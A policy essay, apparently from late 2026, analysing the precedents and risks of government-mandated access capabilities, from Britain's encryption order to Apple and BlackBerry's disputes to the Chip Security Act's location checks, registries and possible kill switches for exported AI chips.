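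The intruders in Greece listened to calls, and the Juniper intruders could have read encrypted traffic. Intruders at Google and the FBI obtained information about surveillance targets, and Salt Typhoon obtained both communications and information about targets. All these cases involve access to information, so they bear most directly on compulsory model access, where officials may receive secrets that they then have to guard. In none of them did an outsider take over a legally required power to stop a system. That is only weak evidence that shutdown powers are safe, since governments have seldom required them and outsiders have had little opportunity to take them over.

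Attacks on systems that companies built for their own purposes give better evidence about stopping. In June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence took over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to spread NotPetya, malicious software that wrecked computers at companies around the world. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers attacked the network that the American company Viasat used to manage its satellite modems. They used ordinary management commands to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe.

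The Viasat attack is probably the closest precedent for the theft of an AI kill switch. The attackers used their power once, at the start of a war, so they did not need the lasting, secret presence that made the Greek wiretaps valuable. The attack also weakens the claim that a stopped system can simply be turned back on, because Viasat had to replace many modems.

For locating chips, the breaches at Google and the FBI are more instructive than the Greek case, although the Greek software did report where its targets were. Like a list of surveillance targets, a central register of exported AI chips, such as the one Huizenga's text would allow, would be compact and useful to a spy as soon as he had copied it, and its owner might not notice the theft. These cases therefore count more heavily against keeping such a register than against checking a chip's location. If the authority checks a chip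 and keeps no lasting record of where it was, a later thief has much less to take.

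## Do other governments demand what one has obtained?

Governments often demand access that a company is already able to give, but examples of a government making such a demand because another had done so first are much harder to find. Opponents of mandates tend to combine two separate claims when they warn that Beijing will ask for whatever Washington or London obtains. The first, about precedent, is that a country's mandate encourages other countries to pass their own, perhaps against different companies and products. The second, about reuse, is that another government uses the same capability that a company built for the first government, sometimes without passing a new law.

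If a legislature declines to require a capability, other governments cannot reuse it, because it does not exist. The decision stops them from imposing the same requirement themselves only if they were waiting for an example.

### Britain's orders to Apple

British ministers can give a company a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that the notice obliges the company to develop and keep the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, and the company may not reveal it without the minister's permission.

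In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice covering users of iCloud, Apple's online storage service, anywhere in the world. The Washington Post first reported the notice on February 7. Apple normally holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backups and photos, so it can decrypt them for the police. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps those keys only on the customer's devices.

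Within weeks Apple withdrew the setting from Britain. New users there could no longer turn it on, and existing users would have to turn it off themselves because Apple could not do it for them. Apple told customers that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. British users lost the option of end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, but iMessage and health records remained end-to-end encrypted.

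American politicians objected quickly. Wyden and Biggs (2025), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman, wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, that Apple does not make different encryption software for each market, so a backdoor built for Britain would end up in American phones. They wanted her to give Britain an ultimatum and to reconsider intelligence sharing if it refused. Biggs also proposed using the 30-day termination clause in the agreement that lets each country's police request data directly from the other's companies, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers find bipartisanship in opposition to UK's order*. Gabbard replied that she shared their "grave concern" and that neither Apple nor the British government had told her about the order before the press reported it (ODNI, 2025).

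On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the mandate. In September Britain issued another order, limited to British users' data, according to Reuters' *UK presses Apple for ‘back door’ to Britons’ iCloud data*. Two senior British government figures told the Financial Times that the US government was by then no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount this in a judgment for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance.

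After the tribunal dismissed Apple's original challenge because of a "change of circumstances", Apple brought a new one in July 2026. On November 19, 2026, the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri write that no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still could not turn on the setting as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

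The British government answers that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). That fairly describes iCloud with its ordinary settings, but for customers who hold their own keys, Apple would have to regain an ability it deliberately gave up.

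As far as is publicly known, Apple never built the worldwide capability, so no other government has been able to reuse it. The withdrawal had a smaller effect of that kind, because Apple can read a new British customer's backups and American courts, whose orders it also obeys, can therefore obtain them. The withdrawal also qualifies what Wyden and Biggs wrote about a single product. Apple ships the same software everywhere, so a flaw in the shared code would have affected users in every country, but it can switch off an option in one country, as it did in Britain.

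The case provides less evidence about precedent. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* warns that such orders embolden other states to force companies to hand over private data. This is plausible but hard to check, since a government that copied Britain would probably keep its order secret too. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that President Trump, who thought the influence ran the other way, called the British demand "something that you hear about with China".

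### Apple in California and in China

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple had already given investigators the phone's older iCloud backups, which it could decrypt because it held the keys. To open the phone itself, Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system that let the FBI guess the passcode without limit.

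In 2016, Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, arguing partly that other governments would want the software once it existed. The Justice Department dropped the case that March, after an outside contractor got into the phone. Apple never had to write the software, so nobody learned whether other governments would have demanded it.

Apple gave way in China two years later. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required it to use a Chinese operator for iCloud on the mainland, and in February 2018 it transferred customers' accounts to GCBD and began storing the keys to those accounts in China. The Chinese police could then use Chinese law to get readable data from Apple, whereas they had needed American legal help while the keys were in the United States. Apple said it had argued against the requirement and would control the keys itself.

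This is probably the clearest example of reuse in Apple's history, but it is an awkward one for opponents of mandates because no American law had made Apple keep those keys. Apple kept them largely so that customers who forgot a password could recover their photos, and American police could also get the data with a warrant. China could make use of the ability because it existed, whatever the reason for it. A mandate adds to this danger mainly by preventing a company from giving up such an ability.

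### BlackBerry's two services

In the summer of 2010, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates threatened to block services on the BlackBerry, then the standard phone for business email. Its Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM), could unscramble messages on its consumer service. On its business service, only the customer's employer had the keys, and RIM said it could not supply a copy because it never had one (RCR Wireless, 2010).

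RIM's co-chief executive, Mike Lazaridis, said that if governments couldn't deal with an encrypted internet, "they should shut it off". InformationWeek's *Blackberry CEO Should Tell Saudi Arabia To Pound Sand* applauded the remark. Saudi Arabia ordered operators to suspend BlackBerry's messaging service in August and relented within about a week. The Emirates announced a ban from October 11 and called it off three days before, saying that BlackBerry now complied with its rules. Neither government published what RIM had agreed to, so these two disputes are weak evidence about what governments can obtain by making threats.

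India's dispute is better documented. India sought access to both services between 2007 and 2012, and pressed harder after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) brief on Indian encryption policy treats these demands as an early sign of pressure on companies to store data locally. In early 2012 RIM set up a server in Mumbai through which Indian agencies could reach consumer accounts. The agencies did not get readable business email, and the government decided that those accounts were not of "high concern". It might have decided otherwise if RIM had held the keys.

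RIM insisted that it had never given one government anything it had not offered to all the others, according to The Washington Times (2010). RIM was denying that it had made secret deals, but a company that treats every government alike has no principled way to refuse Saudi Arabia something it already does for Canada.

The timing also suggests that governments learn from one another's demands. The Saudi threat came within days of the Emirati one, and India set its own deadline less than two weeks later. All three had wanted access for some time, so the Emirati threat may have affected when the other two acted more than it affected what they wanted.

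In 2015 Pakistan demanded access to BlackBerry's business service, and BlackBerry announced that it would leave the country. Pakistan dropped the demand before the company left.

### One wiretap feature for every country

The strongest evidence of reuse comes from telephone exchanges. After Iran's disputed election in June 2009, customers there tried to organise a boycott of Nokia, whose joint venture with Siemens had supplied a mobile network that could tap calls. Harris and Morris (2009), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, replied in *Dealing with the devil* that changing networks would not help. They traced the capability to CALEA, the American wiretap law of 1994. Manufacturers had complied with it, and with similar laws elsewhere, by making wiretapping a standard feature of their equipment.

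Isa Saharkhiz, an Iranian journalist, and his son sued the manufacturer, the joint venture Nokia Siemens Networks, over his treatment by the Iranian authorities. In *Response to lawsuit filed by Isa and Mehdi Saharkhiz*, the company argued that they had sued the wrong party, and agreed that interception became standard "at the insistence of the United States and European nations". In *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran*, it said that the system it had supplied could monitor only local voice calls, and that Iranian law, like the law in most countries, required an interception capability.

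The company was more contrite before the European Parliament. In Nokia Siemens Networks' *Statement to the [European Parliament] Public Hearing on New Information Technologies*, it acknowledged credible reports that Iran had used telecoms monitoring to suppress dissent and said it should have understood the country better beforehand. Until 2009, it had also worked on monitoring centres in Iran, which went beyond the standard feature.

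Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, took the same approach to its products. *VoIP CALEA interfaces*, a 2006 post to a network engineers' mailing list from Cisco's side, explains that the company designed its interception technology around the laws of Western democracies. Anticipating a question about China, the writer added that Cisco delivers one common technology, which each user configures to fit local law. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the FBI spent about $450 million on licences for the wiretap software in American carriers' exchanges. These payments helped manufacturers recover some of the development cost, so selling the feature elsewhere was presumably cheap. The feature also reached buyers who hadn't asked for it, as Prevelakis and Spinellis found at Vodafone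 Greece.

In Russia, Nokia's equipment had to connect to SORM, the state's interception system. Nokia (2022) denied making, installing or servicing any part of SORM. It said that its products had only a standard interface, which another company's equipment adapted to Russian requirements, and that it could not control or interfere with interception in its customers' networks. This may well excuse Nokia, but it also means that neither the manufacturer nor the governments that had first required the interface could withdraw it from an operator that served a repressive state.

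It is less certain that American law caused the surveillance. Governments tapped phones long before 1994, and Russia was building its own system in the 1990s. Harris and Morris write that CALEA "led to similar mandates around the world", but European governments adopted a common list of wiretap requirements in January 1995, only three months after CALEA became law. The FBI had been discussing such requirements with foreign police forces since 1993, so this looks more like a joint project than one country copying another. Iran could have insisted on wiretapping capability as a condition of sale, or bought from a Chinese manufacturer. The Western rules made the capability cheap and ordinary, which probably helped Iran, but Iran would very likely have found another way to tap phones.

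### Who copies whom

The best evidence for precedent comes from allies. Australia's 2018 law on access to encrypted data took the term "technical capability notices" from the British act of two years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) partly attributed both countries' direction on encryption to the principles that Levy and Robinson of GCHQ had just published. That seems to overstate the principles' influence, because Australia's bill had been in parliament for two months when they appeared. Australia also added a limit that forbids its government from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products.

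Authoritarian governments have needed less of a precedent to make such demands. In 1999 China effectively banned foreign encryption products that lacked a permit. That same year the United States, having already failed to establish key escrow at home, announced that it would lift most of its export controls on encryption. This evidently didn't persuade China to show similar restraint. Governments can also follow an example that the original country has abandoned. Indian officials were seriously considering key escrow in 2011, more than a decade after Washington had given up on it.

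Other governments can still cite democratic practice as an excuse for their own demands. When China passed a counterterrorism law in December 2015 that required companies to help with decryption, a Chinese legislative official said the rule was basically the same as what other major countries did. Such excuses make it harder for a foreign government to object and for a company to present its refusal as a matter of principle.

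Foreign objections worked to some extent here too. An early draft of the Chinese law would have made companies hand over their encryption keys, and China removed that requirement after President Obama and American companies protested. In 2003, China had ordered that all Wi-Fi equipment sold there use a Chinese encryption method whose details it kept secret. The order would have forced foreign manufacturers to work with one of a few Chinese companies, and China dropped it under pressure from its trading partners.

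A government that objects to another government's demand is usually protecting its own citizens, as the American objection to Britain's order shows. The United States wanted to keep Britain away from Americans' data, and it had the intelligence relationship and the data agreement to bargain with. It apparently lost interest once the order covered only British users. People whose own government makes the demand therefore get little help from foreign governments.

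### When a demand succeeds

The disputes between governments and Apple or BlackBerry divide fairly neatly according to what the company could already do:

| Demand | Could the company already do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2015–16: iCloud backups of the San Bernardino phone | Yes | Apple handed them over |
| US, 2016: unlocking the phone itself | No | Apple refused, and the FBI paid someone else |
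| China, 2018: local storage of iCloud data and keys | Yes | Apple complied |
| India, to 2012: BlackBerry consumer messages | Yes | Access through a server in Mumbai |
| India, to 2012: readable BlackBerry business email | No | India stopped insisting |
| Pakistan, 2015: BlackBerry business service | No | BlackBerry prepared to leave, and Pakistan gave way |
| Britain, from 2025: iCloud data under Advanced Data Protection | No | Apple withdrew the setting, and the case continues |

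The table lists famous disputes, so companies that quietly built something new on request would not appear in it. Britain also got a good part of what it wanted. Still, the pattern supports the engineers who would rather a company be unable to comply.

A government has more leverage over a company when its market is large, because the company would lose more by leaving. BlackBerry could credibly threaten to leave Pakistan, whereas Apple made most of its phones in China and sold a great many there. Local courts can also reach data on local servers, and police can arrest local staff. Such pressure works best when the company is able to comply. In March 2016 Brazilian police detained a Facebook executive for a night because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over a suspect's messages. The police still did not get the messages, which WhatsApp said it did not have.

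Secrecy prevents customers and other governments from organising against a demand. American officials began pressing Britain only after a newspaper revealed the order. Even in 2026, Britain let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but forbade it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress, according to a letter from Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson that Carmichael and colleagues quote. Wyden (2025) had asked Gabbard for a public assessment of the threat from secret British demands on American companies. An AI mandate that requires every order to be published would deny this secrecy to the government that passes it, but it could not stop a second government from gagging the company.

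### Are AI chips and models sold the same way?

Developers that run models on their own computers can choose which countries to serve and apply different rules in each, so one government's restriction need not affect users elsewhere, much as Apple could withdraw its setting from Britain alone. Access to the model itself is harder to confine to one country because customers in many countries often use the same weights. A procedure built for European inspectors would give them access to a model that Americans use too, and other governments would know that the company could offer them the same access.

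Open-weight models are closer to telephone exchanges, because everyone downloads the same files. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, users abroad who ran it on their own machines found that it still avoided subjects that China censors. China's chatbot rules had spread through a product, although no foreign government had adopted them. Unlike an exchange's owner, users could retrain the model to remove the restriction, and some did.

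Chips fall somewhere in between. Nvidia has sold versions with reduced performance in China to comply with American export rules, so it could presumably turn on a tracking feature only where the law required one. But a location check required on exported chips would be intended for use abroad from the start, whereas the wiretapping feature CALEA required was intended for American networks and spread abroad as a side effect.

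A government with the capability on its territory might not control it. Whoever ran a telephone exchange could use its wiretapping function, which is why a feature designed for the FBI also worked for Iran. But only the holder of the signing key could control a chip that needs a signed licence, wherever the chip was. China's treatment of iCloud suggests that a government with a large market would ask for a separate key for the chips on its territory and a local company to hold it.

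That reuse would be less alarming than a shared wiretap. A government can already stop the chips in its own country by sending police to the data centre or cutting off the electricity. Its own key would make this quicker and perhaps more selective, but wouldn't let it stop chips anywhere else. A wiretap in India, by contrast, would also expose the secrets of people in London who exchange messages with someone in Delhi.

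The dangerous demand would be for a key that also worked abroad, similar in reach to Britain's original order to Apple. Nvidia could refuse more easily if an American agency held the only such key, because it could truthfully say it had nothing to hand over. If Nvidia held the key itself, a government with power over enough of its sales or employees could pressure it as other governments have pressured Apple and BlackBerry.

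## Is checking where chips are a backdoor?

A check that only times a chip's replies gives nobody access to the chip or control over it, so it is not a backdoor by the usual definition. It is still a mandated capability if the law requires a company to be able to locate equipment it has already sold. The danger depends less on the timing than on the list of chips that someone has to keep and on what happens to a chip that doesn't respond.

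### What a reply time reveals

In the automated version, called ping-based or delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key built into it, so the server can verify which chip answered.

The chip's maximum distance is half the signal's round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed, which is about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away (200,000 × 0.005). The true distance is usually much less, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A very cautious inspector could use the speed of light in empty space, which would raise the limit to about 1,500 km.

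Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 1,800 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules China out on either figure. The reply does not show whether the chip is in Malaysia, Singapore or Sumatra. Replies to other servers would narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

Greater precision requires servers very close to the data centres. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that pings can place a chip within about 50 miles, which needs a round trip of about 0.8 milliseconds. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the best achievable figure is about 20 miles. That is still too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. GPS is much more precise, but IAPS's *Location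 Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank proposal, favours timing because it is harder to falsify. GPS signals also don't pass easily through data centre walls.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is poor evidence that it is far away. The chip may have gone to China, or the network may just be busy.

A location check gives the server the chip's identity and approximate location. Repeated checks also show whether the chip has moved or gone offline, but not what it is computing or who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. A Chinese-owned company can also keep its chips in the United States, where they would pass any location check. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* traced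 two of Nvidia's Californian customers to Chinese owners.

Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* treats this as a reason to vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud services instead. The Commerce Department has since moved partly in that direction, issuing rules in November 2026 to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in third countries.

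### What the Chip Security Act requires

The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would cover advanced AI chips exported from the United States or moved between or within foreign countries. The Commerce Department would have to require each chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it, as far as is practicable. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures.

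Pings are therefore only one way to comply. A company could also rely on inspections, or on a certificate from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Commerce would decide which methods count. A data centre with no internet connection could not answer pings, but it could use one of the other methods.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original bill and finds that Congress has weakened it:

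| | Bill of May 2025 | House committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rules for reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of "enhanced" mechanisms due | After one year | After two years |
| If Commerce finds one appropriate | It must require it | It may require it, within two more years |

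The last row matters most to the argument about kill switches. The Senate's 2025 version would have required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. A kill switch is one such method. Critics who said the bill mandated a kill switch were wrong, but they had some reason to worry, because Commerce would have had to require any enhanced mechanism it judged appropriate.

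Supporters make the opposite mistake. Their paper *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nobody may construe the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. As worded, the clause only denies that the bill requires them, and the disclaimer in Huizenga's June amendment has the same limit. To forbid them, Congress would have to write that the department *may not* require them. As the text stands, a later Commerce Secretary could argue that the optional power over enhanced mechanisms, or some older export-control power, allows the department to require them.

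Supporters also play down how much the government would learn, saying that location data would stay with companies, which would contact the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The committee's text goes further, requiring a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country. A broken connection could meet that test. Commerce could also keep a record of chip locations and users, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that the data stays with companies.

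Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Huizenga, Representative Bill Foster and others introduced a companion bill in the House. The idea gained support that July, when the White House's AI Action Plan told officials to explore location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. After the committee vote and Huizenga's amendment, negotiators considered adding the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

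*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's agreement on December 3, 2026 was the last one needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three chip bills. As of December 4, the Act was not yet law. Negotiators were expected to release the final defence text within days, which will show whether the kill-switch clause survived.

### What CSET recommends

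*Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, cites one estimate that smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user, and any of these sales can hide a diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits abroad.

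American agents have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices are closer to what people fear from a tracked chip than anything in the bill, because the buyer doesn't know about them.

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a more systematic comparison, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. It covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, pings, and a method that infers a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The report assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and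 some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The researchers describe the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

Earlier estimates were lower. IAPS estimated that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the top of that range is about the price of 300 H100 chips. If CSET is right that the cost is more than trivial, most of it presumably goes on staff, inspections and false alarms.

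CSET's preferred system would use pings to generate leads and inspectors to follow them up. At first, BIS would let companies choose any method that met the criteria, and after a trial it could make one method compulsory. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip was supposed to be, even after repeated changes of ownership. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party.

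The researchers want a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip company that investigates its own customers has a conflict of interest. This separates the seller from the inspector, but it does much less for a customer who distrusts the US government, since a US agency would certify the inspector and could presumably withdraw that certification. A body that answered to several governments might reassure such a customer, but BIS would probably find it slower and less useful.

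CSET writes that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that reduce its net value and have received too little attention. The checks have limited precision and cannot show who is using a chip. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

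Location checks would help enforcers decide where to look. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had "no idea" which chips to investigate once they were overseas. With the checks, it could set aside the great majority and concentrate on the rest. That seems a real but modest benefit, and the obvious ways to increase it are all more intrusive. To find out who is using a chip, the authorities would have to monitor the chip's customers or the work it does. To defeat a capable state, they would need stronger hardware that could also enforce limits.

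### What the industry said and what Nvidia did

In May 2025 Nvidia was saying publicly that it could not track its chips after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the technology needed to track them was already built in. Independent experts agreed with him, and two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracked AI chips across its own data centres.

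That July the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements and to hold a full feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Supporters reply that the trade groups want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it on that scale.

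Nvidia had meanwhile announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. The free software, from December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips' health, check their integrity and see where they are. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

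In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the bill's measures were feasible, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him admitting that "they never put anything in writing". Foster has an interest in the story because he cosponsors the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

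Nvidia's conduct since then makes his account easier to believe. On November 30 the company announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Bloomberg described the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

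After this, it is hard to call the basic technology "potentially infeasible", but a tool that works for 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate may still not work when owners want to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports that are available only on Nvidia's two newest families of chips. Researchers have demonstrated pings on the older H100, but many chips already in use would still be outside Nvidia's system.

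Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), warned readers not to mistake the tool for a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Dylan Martin in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that his company would promise to install the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips.

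Nvidia has largely lost the ability to claim that it cannot locate the chips this capability covers. No statute caused this, although pressure from Congress surely helped. Something similar happened with Apple's iCloud keys in China. Voting down the Chip Security Act would therefore no longer keep the capability from being created, but it would leave Nvidia free to drop it.

### China's questions about the H20

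On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip it made for China. The US government had blocked the chip's sale in April and agreed to let sales resume about two weeks before the summons.

The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking, and to American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Nvidia denied that the chip did, and the following week published its post against backdoors and kill switches.

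In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, whereas its total revenue from China had been $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Washington then allowed sales of the more powerful H200. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though less advanced chips still earned it $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter.

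The evidence that the tracking bill caused these losses is weak. Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, and accusing an American rival of hiding backdoors helps build one whether or not officials believe the accusation. Chinese buyers also kept paying smugglers for Nvidia's chips, which they probably wouldn't have done in such numbers if they had thought Washington could switch the chips off.

The episode does show that a proposal alone can raise the question. A foreign regulator cited American politicians as its reason for suspicion even though Congress had not passed the bill, Nvidia had not built the feature and the bill did not require a kill switch. The bill matters more for customers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf, where Nvidia can sell its best chips and wants to keep doing so. Transformer says tracking could drive such buyers to China's Huawei, though it notes that Chinese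 chips remain far behind. Supporters expect the reverse, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to block their sale to whole regions.

### Who would want a list of the world's AI chips?

A smuggler will not volunteer a stolen chip for a location check. A missing response is informative only if someone knows which chips should respond and where they should be. This is why IAPS suggested a central registry and why CSET wants one body to be responsible for every chip's intended location. Keeping no list would be safest against thieves, but the checks would then miss most of the chips they are meant to find.

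Large data centres are hard to hide because anyone can see the buildings and estimate their electricity use. A list of chip locations would also show how many chips each data centre held, who owned them, and which small, inconspicuous sites had chips. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to work out how much computing power each American ally had, and perhaps which customers did military work. In a war, an enemy could use it to choose targets. Smugglers could learn which chips the authorities had lost track of, and Nvidia's competitors could learn who its customers were.

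If Nvidia held the list, other governments could demand the part about their own territory, and perhaps more. If BIS held it, foreign courts could not force it to disclose the list, but every foreign customer would have to trust the US government. A third party would be subject to the laws of whatever country it was in.

Theft is probably the larger danger, given the FBI's recent breaches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also fears that an attacker could exploit the checking software to find chips in sensitive American systems, or to disable them. The fear about finding chips is reasonable if companies install the same software in the United States and abroad. To disable chips, an attacker would need a flaw that gives access from the location software to the rest of the machine. Any software on a network can have such a flaw, including the monitoring tools that data centres already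 run, so the added risk is real but not unique to location checks.

A later American administration would also inherit the record. An official who wanted to pressure an ally could use it to see how much that ally depends on American chips. The committee's text makes the record optional, so an administration could start keeping it even if the previous one had declined to.

Rehman wants to require Commerce to keep the record of chip locations, because it could help verify a future AI treaty as well as catch smugglers. Anyone who, like Barnett, wants to keep the option of restraining AI has reason to agree. A compromise would be to record only where each chip is supposed to be and whether it passed its latest check, not its past movements. Exporters already have much of that information in their sales records. This smaller record would still be worth stealing, but a thief would learn less from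 it.

### From a check to a condition

In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned for regulators to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act includes the tracking. According to Newsroom America, Foster said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and the licence would be verified before a chip could connect.

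The worry that a location check could become a condition for the chip to run is plausible, because one of the Act's cosponsors wants something close to that. His plan for a separate bill is good evidence that the Act does not already impose such a condition.

Checking where a chip is differs technically from controlling whether it runs. A timing check can run alongside a chip's ordinary work, and supporters are right that such software could not switch the chip off. A licensing system also needs a lock in the chip or its firmware, which Reuters reported would be more complex than location verification. But a government that already had a list of chips, a way to identify each one and servers to query them would have much of the rest of a licensing system. For existing chips, a mandatory firmware update might add the lock.

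A company can also get part of the same effect by contract. Nvidia has made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A provider that refuses can keep using its current chips but may find it harder to buy more. This penalty is milder than a remote shutdown, and sellers have always been able to impose it.

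Errors would matter much more if failing a check stopped the chip. Suppose, using invented figures, that smugglers have diverted 2% of 2 million exported chips and that the system flags 95% of the diverted chips. It also flags 3% of the lawful chips because of faults or poor connections. The system would then flag 38,000 diverted chips and 58,800 lawful ones, so about three in five flags would be false alarms.

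That is an excellent result for an investigator, because about 39% of the flagged chips would be smuggled, compared with 2% of all chips, and a second check or a phone call would clear many of the others. But if chips stopped automatically when they failed the check, 58,800 chips whose owners had done nothing wrong would shut down at the same error rate. Anyone who could disrupt the servers or the connections to them could shut down many more.

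## Who can use a power to shut down AI systems?

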